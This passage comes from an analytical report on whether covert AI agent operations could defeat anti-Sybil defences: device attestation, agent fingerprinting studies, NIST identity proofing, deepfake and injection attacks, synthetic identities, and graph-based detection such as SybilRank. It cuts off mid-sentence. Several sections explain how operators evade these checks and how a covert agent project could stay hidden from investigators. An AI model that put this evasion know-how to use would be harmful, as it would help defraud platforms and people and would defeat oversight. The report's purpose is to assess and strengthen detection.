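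*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) sets out the steps of attestation. When an app starts, its server sends the phone a challenge. The phone signs a statement about the app and the state of the device, using a private key that never leaves protected hardware. The server checks the signature against the matching public key and the maker's certificates, then applies its own policy to the statement's contents.

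Google's older system, SafetyNet, worked in a similar way, except that Google's servers signed the result. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes how the server's challenge contained a fresh number each time, which stops anyone from presenting an old statement as new. According to *Vronicle* (2021), the signed report let any party check that a device had legitimate hardware, a legitimate operating system and the app it claimed to have. Google began replacing SafetyNet with Play Integrity in 2024, according to *ARAP* (2024).

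None of this identifies who is using the phone. The statement is equally valid whether that is the owner, a hired worker or an AI agent. It also describes the app only as it was when it loaded.

Attestation forces an operator to obtain real devices. If a platform allows three accounts per phone, an operator needs 100 phones to run 300 accounts. But the limit holds only if the platform can recognise a phone it has seen before. Otherwise the operator can reuse one phone for any number of accounts, as Douceur's attacker could with puzzles.

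### Phone farms

Some operators buy the phones. HUMAN Security (2026), which sells fraud detection, described a trade in physical and virtual phone farms that it calls FunFoneFarm. Sellers on open and dark-web marketplaces supply software to run the phones and a chassis to connect them. Some providers lease access to phones over the internet, so customers don't need to own any.

According to HUMAN Security, operators can now use AI to manage the phones with plain-language instructions, generate scam profiles and automate parts of the conversation with victims. The company says this lets a few people control many devices.

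That is plausible, but HUMAN Security sells protection against phone farms, and its announcement gives no number of phones, accounts or victims. The software also isn't necessarily an AI agent in the sense used here. If a person tells it what each group of phones should do, AI makes the operator's work easier but doesn't decide what the accounts do each day.

Physical phones in a farm have genuine hardware, so they should be able to produce genuine attestations. This should be harder for virtual phones, which have no protected hardware of their own. A platform that requires attestation would therefore push operators towards physical phones, which someone has to buy, house and power.

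### Agents that identify themselves

Some AI agents identify themselves to websites through a scheme called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator registers a public key and the agent signs its requests, so a site can check which operator the requests come from. The scheme is voluntary, and people running covert agents have no reason to join it.

A signature also doesn't prove that the visitor is an agent. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that an ordinary script can use an agent's signed identity, just as it can use a person's password. They propose asking the visitor questions about a short generated report, which a language model can answer easily but a simple script cannot. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly. This test might help a service that wants to admit agents and exclude scripts, but an agent posing as a person could decline to take it.

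### How well fingerprints identify AI agents

Several teams have tested whether a site can recognise agents that don't announce themselves. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had agents and students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built pages with hidden buttons and delayed responses to bring out differences between agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded Anthropic's Claude as it worked through ten web tasks. Some members of this last team work for Kontext, a security company.

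The table reports accuracy, which is the share of visits a classifier labels correctly, and F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Study | AI agents | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 students, 546 runs | F1 of 0.82 from browser attributes, 0.999 from behaviour |
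| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents | The researchers, on two computers | 99.3% accuracy from address, encryption and browser attributes |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents | Visitors with the same instructions | 100% accuracy from network data and behaviour |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude, 1,025 sessions | Over 14,000 sessions of people solving CAPTCHAs | Found every agent session |
| Xu and Li | 3 agent set-ups | 12 participants | 95.8% average accuracy |

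These scores are high, but the samples of people are too small to show how many genuine users a platform would flag. Wang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes when it combined browser attributes with behaviour, but it was tested on a fifth of the runs, which would include about 109 by people. That result is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, or almost 30,000 people in every million. Xu and Li's classifiers recognised all 24 human visits in their test, which is compatible with an error rate of nearly 12%.

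A detector's flags are also less reliable when agents are rare. One of Choudhary and colleagues' simpler detectors found every agent, and 99.4% of the sessions it flagged were agents. But a third of the sessions in that test came from agents, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the others. At that error rate, if agents made up only 1% of visits, nearly a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

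In Wang and colleagues' study, behaviour was stronger evidence than browser attributes. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked instead of moving across the screen as people's did. People also typed more slowly and less evenly than the agents. Browser attributes did worse mainly because three of the agents ran on the same computers and so had the same fingerprints.

However, behaviour depends on the task. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser attributes brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Choudhary and colleagues' comparison has a related weakness. Their human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs and their agent sessions came from other tasks, so a classifier could have partly learned to distinguish the tasks instead of distinguishing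 humans from agents.

It is also unclear whether fingerprints can distinguish accounts run by AI agents from accounts automated in other ways. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their signal comes from the software that controls the browser, not from the agent's reasoning, so an ordinary script that uses the same software should leave the same trace.

Detectors that sites already use seem to do less well. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, as most commercial products do, and three labelled 30% to 39% of agent sessions human. Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, which protects many websites, and these fully blocked one of seven agents. That agent is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, two agents got past every defence, although the researchers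 could still recognise both from their fingerprints. Some agents have modes advertised as stealthy, but these often made them easier to detect.

All five studies tested agents the researchers had chosen in advance. A covert project would probably use its own agent, and no platform would have examples of it to train on. Wang and colleagues say their classifier isn't designed to identify an unfamiliar agent, though they think some differences between agents and people may carry over to it.

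### Cloud browsers, real phones and a user's own browser

An agent in a commercial cloud browser leaves traces of the company that runs the browser. Fayolle et al. and Wang et al. both found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and the same unusual screen size. A platform could recognise the product from these values, but thousands of unrelated customers would look like one device, and only the cloud company's records could separate them. If a covert project built its own cloud browsers, their fingerprint might be rare enough to link its accounts, even if the platform could not identify the agent.

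On real phones, each account can have a genuine device, a valid attestation and a mobile carrier's IP address. The platform might still notice that many accounts use the same few models, share a Wi-Fi connection or are active at the same hours. The phones are also physical evidence, with purchase records and a location that an inspector could visit. The five studies measured agents in web browsers, so it is unclear how well a platform could recognise an agent's behaviour on phones.

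An agent running in a consenting user's own browser uses that person's address and device, and often the cookies from their earlier visits. Fayolle and colleagues found that such agents usually sent the same encryption messages as ordinary browsers, so a site had to rely on browser attributes and behaviour to detect them. Even a correctly detected agent may just be someone's legitimate personal assistant. If a project worked through many consenting users, their accounts would have no device or address in common. The platform also could not see the coordinating instructions, because they would pass directly between the project and the users' browsers.

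## Identity documents, face checks and synthetic identities

A phone number or a device ties an account to equipment. To tie it to a person, a service has to ask for an identity document and usually a picture of the user's face. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges generally run these know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and some social platforms ask for a document when they doubt an account. An AI agent has no face or birth certificate, so these checks could be the hardest for it to pass, but much depends on whether the service compares what it receives with anything outside the user's control.

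### A remote check from start to finish

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants services to check identities. NIST wrote them for federal agencies, but other organisations may adopt them. A social network that asks for a driving licence may still check identities much less thoroughly than the guidelines specify.

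A remote check usually begins when the user photographs a document. The guidelines require the user to take the picture during the session rather than upload a stored scan, and the software must check that the document is physically present.

Software then looks for signs of forgery by checking the layout and security features and comparing the printed details with those in the barcode or machine-readable strip. NIST allows the software to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. The chip in a modern passport is much stronger evidence, because the issuing state signs the data on it with a key that forgers don't have.

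Next, the service compares the user's details with outside records, which may belong to the body that issued the document, such as a state's motor-vehicle department, or to a regulated company such as a credit bureau. NIST requires this comparison even at its lowest level of assurance, along with a check that the person isn't dead. A forged licence that no state issued should fail this comparison, even if the forgery is excellent.

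The face match compares the user's picture with the one on the document. NIST's guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people, and at most one false rejection in 100 comparisons of the same person. No demographic group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. But an operator who puts an invented face on a forged document and presents the same face to the camera will pass the face match, because the faces are the same. The guidelines also allow a service to compare the user's picture with the one that the issuer holds, which the operator can't choose.

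A liveness check then tests whether a live person, and not a picture or generated video, is in front of the camera.

Some services end their identity checks by searching for a new user's face among their existing users. This is the only step aimed directly at Sybil accounts. NIST accepts one false alarm per 1,000 searches, so a service with two million new users a year could wrongly flag 2,000 of them. Because of these errors, and because the two faces may belong to twins, NIST forbids services to refuse anyone over a match until a person has reviewed it. The search works well against an operator who uses one face twice, but it finds nothing if every account has a newly generated face or if the earlier accounts are with another company.

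Suppose a service only just meets NIST's limits, which allow up to 7% of fake faces to pass. If a forged document and a fake face succeed or fail independently, about 0.7% of attempts would get past both checks. They probably aren't independent, since a skilled forger is likely to be good at both. The records comparison would stop most of these attempts, unless the operator also had a real person's details. The document check and the face match would together reject about 11% of genuine users.

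### What each assurance level must establish

NIST defines three identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3.

| Level | What the check must establish | Where it happens | Attacks it aims to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | The identity exists, with some assurance that it belongs to the user | Online or in person | Automated mass enrolment, synthetic identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | The user is the rightful owner of the documents, on more evidence and stricter tests | Online or in person | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception |
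| IAL3 | The same, with a trained member of staff and at least one biometric record | In person | Advanced forgery and theft, more sophisticated deception |

IAL1 doesn't require a face check. A service may instead send a code to an address or phone number that it has confirmed is linked to the identity document. An operator would then need a genuine record and control of that address or number, and an AI agent could do the rest online. IAL3 requires someone to appear in person.

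### Two error rates for liveness

Testers of liveness checks report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check mistakes for genuine users. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it mistakes for attacks. A check can bring its APCER to zero by rejecting everyone, or its BPCER to zero by accepting everyone, so neither rate means much without the other.

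Testers should also calculate the first rate separately for each kind of fake. Suppose a laboratory tries 900 printed photographs and 100 masks, and the check stops every photograph but accepts 50 masks. The overall error rate is only 5%, but the rate for masks is 50%.

NIST requires the share of successful impostor attacks to stay below 7%, but its biometric requirements don't limit how many genuine users a liveness check may reject. A company could therefore meet the standard with a very strict check that turns away genuine users with poor cameras or bad lighting.

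All these rates are for presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds false video into the software at some point between the camera and the system that judges the picture. A check with a perfect score against masks and photographs may never have been tested against injection attacks.

According to Temoshok and colleagues, every form of remote identity check is vulnerable to injection in some way. Liveness checks help a little, because injected video still has to look like a live person, but they don't cover every case. NIST therefore requires services to check video for signs that it was manipulated or didn't come from a real camera. It also recommends attestation, which can help verify the device. In a live video interview, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front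 of their face.

This distinction matters more for AI agents than for most fraudsters, because software needs a person's help to hold a mask up to a phone but can easily handle a video file. So the published error rates for presentation attacks are least informative about the attack an agent would be most likely to attempt.

### Tests on generated documents and faces

Independent researchers have found large gaps in detection, although they mostly tested research software rather than the products that banks buy. For *FantasyID* (2025), Korshunov and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland designed imitation identity cards that belong to no real country but show real people's faces. They printed the cards and photographed them with three devices to get genuine examples. Then they altered the images with generative tools, as a fraudster might. When they set published forgery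 detectors to a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine cards, the detectors missed about half of the altered ones.

Those error rates would make the detector hard to use at a real service. If 100 of every 10,000 documents were forgeries, it would catch 50 of them and also flag 990 genuine documents, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

Fake faces also seem hard to detect. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that circulated online during 2024. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks, which made them barely better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Most of the material came from social media, so the results don't show how well detectors work in a selfie check, where the service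 controls the framing and can ask the user to move.

Companies that sell identity protection have published more dramatic evidence, but they benefit when the threat looks serious. Proof's *The Fraud Files* (2026) cites Group-IB's count of 8,065 attempts to get past one financial institution's liveness checks between January and August 2025. The attackers injected AI-generated images during loan applications. That is about a thousand attempts a month, which suggests that injection has become routine. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, and it can't include attacks that nobody recognised.

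Humanity Protocol, a startup that wants to verify that internet users are human, ran a test whose results promote its own product even more directly. MPost's *Humanity Protocol Experiment Reveals How AI Can Bypass KYC* (2026) describes how six of the startup's staff created four Tinder profiles with generated photographs and used software to hold the conversations. Over two months, the profiles talked to 296 people, and 40 agreed to meet in person. The article gives neither the number of profiles Tinder rejected nor the checks the four had to pass, so it is better evidence about how people respond to a profile than about document or liveness checks.

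### OnlyFake

The best-documented seller of generated documents is OnlyFake, a website run by a Ukrainian, Yurii Nazarenko, which sold pictures of documents rather than physical ones. Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, reports for 404 Media that Nazarenko started by editing passport scans by hand, and a single good fake could take a week. He then made templates and built a site that automatically filled them in with the details a customer typed. He added generative AI later. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site that summarised the interview, says the AI produced faces and backgrounds, so that a licence seemed to be lying on a carpet.

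So most of the gain in scale came from ordinary templates, before the AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York doesn't mention AI in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026). It says OnlyFake offered fake driving licences for all fifty US states and fake passports for about 56 other countries, and sold packages of up to 1,000 fakes. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and made at least 10,000 or so fakes between about 2021 and 2024.

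Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. At the $15 per fake that Cox reports, that would take 80,000 fakes, while the 10,000 that prosecutors give as a minimum would have brought in only $150,000. The real number may be far higher than that minimum. Some fakes may also have cost more, or the cryptocurrency may have gained value.

SecurityLab reports that in 2024 Cox opened an account at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX with a fake document from OnlyFake, and that former employees told him the exchange later tightened its checks. One case doesn't establish how often such checks fail, but it shows that OKX accepted a picture of a document that no authority had issued. Live capture or a comparison with the issuer's records might have prevented this.

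SecurityLab also reports that a group of United Nations experts wrote to OnlyFake in February 2024 to ask for information. The experts said that North Korean IT workers had used its documents to register on freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment systems. Nazarenko declined the request. He had already destroyed his laptop and deleted his email after the first press report about the site. Inspectors trying to trace a covert project through its forger may therefore find that the forger has destroyed the records.

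The FBI got further by buying fake passports, licences and a social security card from the site, starting in May 2024. Nazarenko had also cashed out some of his earnings through an exchange account in his own name. Romania extradited him in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty the following February. In June a judge found that the year he had already spent in custody was enough punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

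### How a synthetic identity acquires a past

A synthetic identity, which combines real and invented data, can acquire a history, whereas a forged picture gives an invented person only a document.

In the United States, building a synthetic identity often starts with a credit application under a name that the credit bureaus don't know. The lender turns it down, but the enquiry itself can lead a bureau to open a file. NIST lists using a fake name to create a credit file as a threat to identity checks. The next lender to check will find a thin file, and eventually one that accepts risky customers may grant a small credit limit. Regular payments raise the credit score over months or years, and larger lenders begin to approve applications. In the usual fraud, the operator then borrows as much as possible and disappears.

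Nobody is likely to report the fraud soon, because a child whose Social Security number the operator used may not apply for credit for another ten years, and the lender sees what looks like an ordinary bad debt.

An operator building a synthetic identity for a covert agent project would have a different motive. The project might need a payment card or a cloud-computing account, and the operator would do best to keep paying the bills. There would then be no bad debt, which normally gives investigators a place to start. Building a payment history would still take time, and extra money wouldn't speed it up, but a patient operator could build many histories in parallel.

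Checking an identity against official records can reveal details that don't belong to the same person. With the holder's consent, the US Social Security Administration can tell a lender whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match its records. A child's number combined with an adult's invented name would fail this check. A lender that asks only a credit bureau may be misled, because the operator's own applications created the file that seems to confirm the identity. Record matching won't expose a stolen identity, whose details all agree, so the service has to rely on the face and the address.

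Shared-attribute analysis compares details across applicants. The same social security number may appear under three names, or fifteen unrelated adults may give the same postal address and have credit files that all began in the same spring. Temoshok and colleagues recommend several checks of this kind, including device fingerprints, the age of a phone or email account, and whether an address is a rented mailbox. Such patterns can point to an operator, which a failed document check alone can't do.

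Many innocent people also look like synthetic identities. A recent immigrant has a thin credit file, and residents of a hostel share an address. NIST wants services to provide trained staff, whom it calls trusted referees, to help people without bank accounts or documents who fail the automatic checks. Each exception costs money, and an operator of fake accounts might try to exploit it.

### The $200 identity

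In September 2026, *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on TechRadar that a complete synthetic identity cost about $200, and other news sites repeated the figure from there. It comes from researchers at Coveron and NordLayer Intelligence, part of a company that sells network security to businesses.

SC Media's *Synthetic ‘digital Frankenstein’ identities sold on dark web for $200* describes sellers who combined stolen data, such as a real social security number, with AI-generated elements that could include a name, an address, a deepfake selfie and a cloned voice. The $200 package came with matching documents, and a deepfake selfie alone cost as little as $10. The article doesn't report how many packages were sold or how often they passed a check. It also doesn't mention a credit history, so the package may describe an invented person with no past.

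The same researchers found eight times as much discussion of deepfakes and synthetic identities in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024. NordLayer (2026) separately reported that posts about deepfake fraud in the first five months of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025 by 39%. These figures measure discussion, so one seller who reposts an advertisement every day would raise them without selling anything.

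Other companies have found quite different prices. AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering group, examined 25 dark-web markets and forums. Biometric Update reported its figures in *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security*, and has also reported Group-IB's prices.

| Researchers | What sellers offered | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| Coveron and NordLayer | Synthetic identity with matching documents | About $200 |
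| Group-IB | Ready-to-use synthetic identity | Up to $15 |
| AMLTRIX | US document scan, selfie and personal data | $45–$100 |
| AMLTRIX | The same for a British identity | $30–$35 |
| AMLTRIX | Cryptocurrency account that has already passed its checks | $200–$400 |

All three sources have a stake in the subject, and the packages vary too much for an average to be useful. The Independent's *How your entire identity could be sold for £30* also notes that AMLTRIX found several listings that were scams aimed at buyers.

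The last row is the most informative because the seller of a verified account has already passed the identity checks. AMLTRIX attributes the higher price to the high failure rate of criminals who try the live checks themselves, which seems reasonable. If a $30 pack were a seller's only expense, a $300 account would pay for ten attempts, though the price also has to cover labour, risk and profit. Verified British business bank accounts cost £900 to £2,000, according to The Independent. A phone verification costs ten or twenty cents, so strict identity checks raise the price of an account by a factor of a thousand or more. Even so, a hundred accounts at $300 would cost $30,000, a small expense for a well-funded AI project.

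### Personhood credentials

Because forgeries have improved, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't depend on documents at sign-up in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one digital credential. The holder could then show any website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

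This is close to the central authority that Douceur thought necessary against Sybil attacks, with privacy added. In one common design, the credential contains a secret number *k*. When its holder visits a site *s*, their device combines *k* and *s* into a pseudonym, *f*(*k*, *s*), and proves mathematically that the pseudonym comes from some valid credential. A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given site, so the site can count their accounts. They get a different pseudonym at another site, and nobody can link the two pseudonyms without *k*, even if the sites and the issuer share their data.

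A site can then limit the number of accounts per credential. If it allows three and accepts credentials from four issuers, one person can open up to twelve accounts. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts would need the credentials of at least 834 people. Unlike puzzles or SIM cards, these credentials don't become cheaper with better hardware.

Enrolment is the hard part, because the issuer has to know that a newcomer hasn't enrolled before under another name. A government can check its existing registers, with whatever errors they contain. A private issuer can compare the newcomer's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, but more comparisons produce more false matches. NIST's limit for comparing two faces is one false match in 10,000. At that rate, a newcomer would falsely match about 1,000 of ten million existing members. An issuer on that scale needs a biometric that distinguishes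 people far better than an ordinary face match does.

World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises with a spherical device and gives them a World ID. Match Group, which owns Tinder, announced a trial of World ID in Japan in 2025. In March 2024, Spain's data-protection agency ordered World to stop scanning. In early 2025, Brazil's agency barred it from paying people for scans, arguing that payment could compromise their consent. Humanity Protocol, the company behind the Tinder experiment, uses palm scans.

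None of this stops a person from handing over a credential. Someone short of money might rent theirs out, and a thief might get one by stealing a phone. Issuers can make long rentals less reliable by having credentials expire or asking holders to appear again from time to time. Adler and colleagues also want people to be able to authorise AI assistants to act for them, so a valid credential would show that a person stood behind an account, but not whether the person or an AI was operating it. Although a single credential is easy to rent, the limit of one per person makes a large network harder to build, because renting 834 credentials means dealing with 834 people, any of whom might talk.

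To protect privacy, personhood credentials are deliberately designed to prevent sites from linking one person's accounts across services, but an inspector would want those links. The credentials could make a large network harder to build and also harder to trace from the outside.

### What an agent has to get from other people

An AI agent can generate a face, but it can't produce the official record that should match it. It has to take a real person's record or wait for one to accumulate under a synthetic identity. If a check requires a live person, the agent also needs someone to appear, and gig workers will sometimes supply live video for a fee.

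Each route leaves different evidence. After a successful check, NIST requires the service to notify a confirmed address or phone number and explain how to dispute the enrolment. This may alert the real owner of a stolen identity, but a notice about a synthetic identity has no such owner to reach. The service may also hold the face image, the document and the device data. An inspector could search the images for repeated faces if the service still has them. Services must publish how long they keep biometric data, and many users would rightly want that period to be short.

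Accomplices leave the most evidence. The Hacker News' *Ukrainian National Sentenced to 5 Years in North Korea IT Worker Fraud* (2026) describes a broker, Oleksandr Didenko, who managed as many as 871 identities. He sold and rented them to North Korean IT workers who wanted remote jobs in the United States, and paid residents of Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep company laptops at home. The laptops made the workers appear to employers to be in the United States when they were in China or elsewhere.

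Investigators could trace the arrangement through a website, laptop deliveries, wages and the payments to hosts. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* reports that one host, Erick Prince, had to forfeit the $89,000 the workers had paid him. He had helped at least three of them over about four years, so investigators did not uncover the scheme quickly.

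A covert project could replace the North Korean worker with an AI agent, and the person hosting the laptops would have little reason to notice. He would know which laptops arrived, what software he installed and who paid him, but he might be unable to tell an investigator whether a person was operating the laptops remotely.

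## Graph analysis of linked accounts

Even if an operator buys a phone number, a device and a document for each account, the accounts are of little use on a social network until they connect to other people. The platform sees every connection, so it can treat accounts as points in a graph, with friendships as the lines between them, and look for groups whose links to everyone else are unusual. The same approach works for other kinds of link, such as sharing a payment card or repeatedly liking the same pages within the same hour.

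### Friendships an operator can't create alone

An operator can link Sybil accounts freely by sending a friend request from one and accepting it from another. A link between a Sybil and a genuine account, known as an attack edge, needs a real person to agree. Early graph-based detectors are based on the assumption that most people turn strangers down, and that an operator can therefore add accounts much faster than attack edges.

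If that is right, only a few links join even a very large set of Sybils to the rest of the network. A random walk that starts at a genuine account and keeps moving to a random friend will rarely cross one of those links. Two early designs, SybilGuard and SybilLimit, used such walks but needed a lot of computation on a large network.

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presented SybilRank, a system that greatly reduced the computation needed for graph analysis of linked accounts. It ranked the 160 million accounts in an artificial network in under 33 hours on eleven rented machines.

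### How SybilRank spreads trust

SybilRank sorts all accounts by how likely they are to be genuine, and staff then inspect them from the bottom of the list to decide which are fake.

It starts from trust seeds, which are accounts that staff have checked by hand and found genuine, and divides a fixed amount of trust equally among them. At each step, every account gives away all its trust in equal shares to its friends, and receives shares from them in return. After step *i*, the trust of account *v* is

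T<sub>i</sub>(v) = Σ T<sub>i−1</sub>(u) / deg(u)

where the sum runs over the friends *u* of *v*, and deg(*u*) is the number of friends that *u* has. If the total trust is 1, this is the probability that a random walk from a seed will be at *v* after *i* steps.

If the steps went on long enough, trust would spread over the whole graph and each account, genuine or fake, would hold an amount proportional to its number of friends. SybilRank therefore stops after about log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of accounts. By then trust should have spread fairly evenly among genuine accounts, but little should have crossed the attack edges.

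Finally, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends. Without this division, accounts would rank high just for having many friends, and an operator could raise the rank of some Sybils by having all the others befriend them. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, extra links among the Sybils made them easier to find.

### An example with seven accounts

Let A, B, C and D be genuine accounts that are all friends with one another, and let X, Y and Z be Sybils that are also all friends with one another. D has accepted a friend request from X, and that friendship is the only attack edge. Staff have checked A, so A starts with all the trust, a total of 1. The base-2 logarithm of the number of accounts, seven, is about 2.8, so trust spreads for three steps.

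At step one, A gives a third of its trust to each of B, C and D. At step two, D divides its third among four friends, so X receives 0.083, the first trust to reach a Sybil. At step three, X splits this equally among Y, Z and D, and receives another 0.056 from D.

| Account | Friends | Trust after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Step 3 divided by friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.306 | 0.185 | 0.062 |
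| B | 3 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| C | 3 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| D | 4 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.259 | 0.065 |
| X | 3 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

The lowest genuine score is A's 0.062, because A passed on its entire score at the start and has received only part of it back. That is 3.3 times the highest Sybil score, X's 0.019. If the steps continued indefinitely, all seven accounts would end with the same score of 0.05.

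Now suppose the operator adds no accounts, but C accepts a request from Y and B accepts one from Z. After three steps the lowest genuine score is 0.042 and all three Sybils score 0.032, so the ratio falls to 1.3. In a real network, variation among genuine scores would easily hide a gap that small.

### The bound on undetected Sybils

Cao and colleagues proved that in a network of *n* accounts with *g* attack edges, at most O(*g* log *n*) Sybils can rank above genuine accounts, or on the order of log *n* for each attack edge. The O notation leaves out a constant multiplier, so the result describes how the limit grows and doesn't give an exact count. If the multiplier were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, up to about 23 Sybils per attack edge could escape detection in a network of 11 million accounts. An operator who wanted 10,000 Sybils to escape would then need at least about 430 genuine users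 to accept a request.

The proof assumes that attack edges are placed at random and that genuine accounts are well connected to one another. An operator who discovered which accounts were seeds could befriend people close to them, and in simulations this made SybilRank less accurate. Using many seeds in different communities limits this loss of accuracy and also keeps genuine users in remote communities from receiving too little trust.

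### The trial at Tuenti

Tuenti was then the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million members. It employed 14 people full time to review the accounts that members reported, and only about 5% of the accounts the reviewers inspected were fake.

For the trial, Cao and colleagues divided an August 2011 snapshot of the network into communities and inspected four accounts in each of the 25 largest. The accounts that passed became the seeds. They also removed the links of accounts with extremely many friends, since some of those were well-maintained fakes, and set aside very new accounts, because a genuine newcomer with two friends can look like a Sybil.

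They then inspected 100 random accounts from each group of 50,000, starting at the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, and so were around 90% of the lowest 200,000. Checking those 200,000 accounts would take staff about 570 hours and find 180,000 fakes. Finding as many from members' reports alone would take about 10,300 hours.

Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to fakes that had befriended many real users and so ranked among them. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether SybilRank found most of them or only those that were easy to detect.

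### Sybils on Renren

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) had already raised the main objection to this approach. The paper examined 667,723 Sybil accounts that had been banned by Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. It puts the share with no link to any other Sybil at over 70% in one place and 80% in another.

The remaining Sybils formed 7,094 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members. The largest group had 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to genuine users (attack edges), or about 155 attack edges per Sybil. Every group had more attack edges than internal links.

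The links between Sybils seem to have been accidental. An operator building a cluster would probably have linked the accounts together first, but among 1,000 Sybils from the largest group, these links appeared at random points in each account's history. Yang and colleagues think the operators' software caused them, because it looked for popular users to befriend, and successful Sybils are popular and accept almost every request.

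The Sybils gained so many real friends by sending a lot of friend requests. Users accepted 26% of their requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary accounts. At a 26% acceptance rate, gaining 155 friends would take about 600 requests, which software can easily send but would be tedious to send by hand. The Sybils also improved their chances by approaching popular users, who are less careful about strangers, and by using photographs of attractive young people.

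Detectors that search for tightly knit groups fail without these clusters. SybilRank doesn't need them, as Cao and colleagues pointed out in reply, because it assumes only that attack edges are few. But Renren had 155 attack edges per Sybil, which contradicts that assumption too. At that ratio, a bound of about 23 undetected Sybils per attack edge would allow far more undetected Sybils than the network contained.

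Cao and colleagues' better reply was that Tuenti and Renren were different kinds of network. Tuenti admitted people by invitation only, so every fake had a link to whoever invited it, and the fakes there did form dense connections with one another. The Renren data may also be somewhat biased. About 100,000 of its Sybils came from a detector that looked for accounts whose friends mostly didn't know each other, which would tend to miss tight clusters. That could explain some of the missing links between Sybils, but not the millions of attack edges.

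### Using the refusals

The Renren Sybils differed from genuine accounts in how often they sent friend requests, what share of those requests people accepted, and how many of their friends were friends with one another. Yang and colleagues set simple thresholds on these three measures, which caught 98.7% of 1,000 Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 genuine accounts. At that error rate, the thresholds would wrongly flag 600,000 people if all 120 million Renren users were genuine, although Renren adjusted the thresholds in practice.

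Later designs added refused friend requests and other negative feedback from users to the graph. Cao and Yang (2013) proposed this in *SybilFence*, acknowledging that Sybils can evade graph-based defences by winning many real friends. An operator that slows down its requests still can't stop people from refusing them.

*Integro*, a system tested in Boshmaf (2016), first predicts which genuine users are likely to befriend fakes, then gives those users' links less weight so that less trust flows through them. In the example above, it would weaken all of D's links if D seemed likely to accept strangers. At Tuenti, it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank.

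All these designs get weaker if fake accounts become better at making friends. Humanity Protocol's Tinder experiment suggests that software can already do this on a dating app, where people expect to meet strangers. On other platforms too, an AI agent that can chat patiently with thousands of people would probably get more of its friend requests accepted than the Renren Sybils did, including by people whom a prediction based on past victims would miss.

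### Accounts that act together

Accounts can be linked by their behavior as well as by friendship. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system at Facebook and Instagram that links accounts when they do the same things at about the same time. One case that motivated it was a group of 450 accounts that uploaded photographs advertising diet pills over a week, all from a few internet addresses.

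SynchroTrap counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, for example an hour. The object can be an internet address, or a target such as a page to like. If A<sub>i</sub> and A<sub>j</sub> are the sets of actions of two accounts, their similarity is the Jaccard index:

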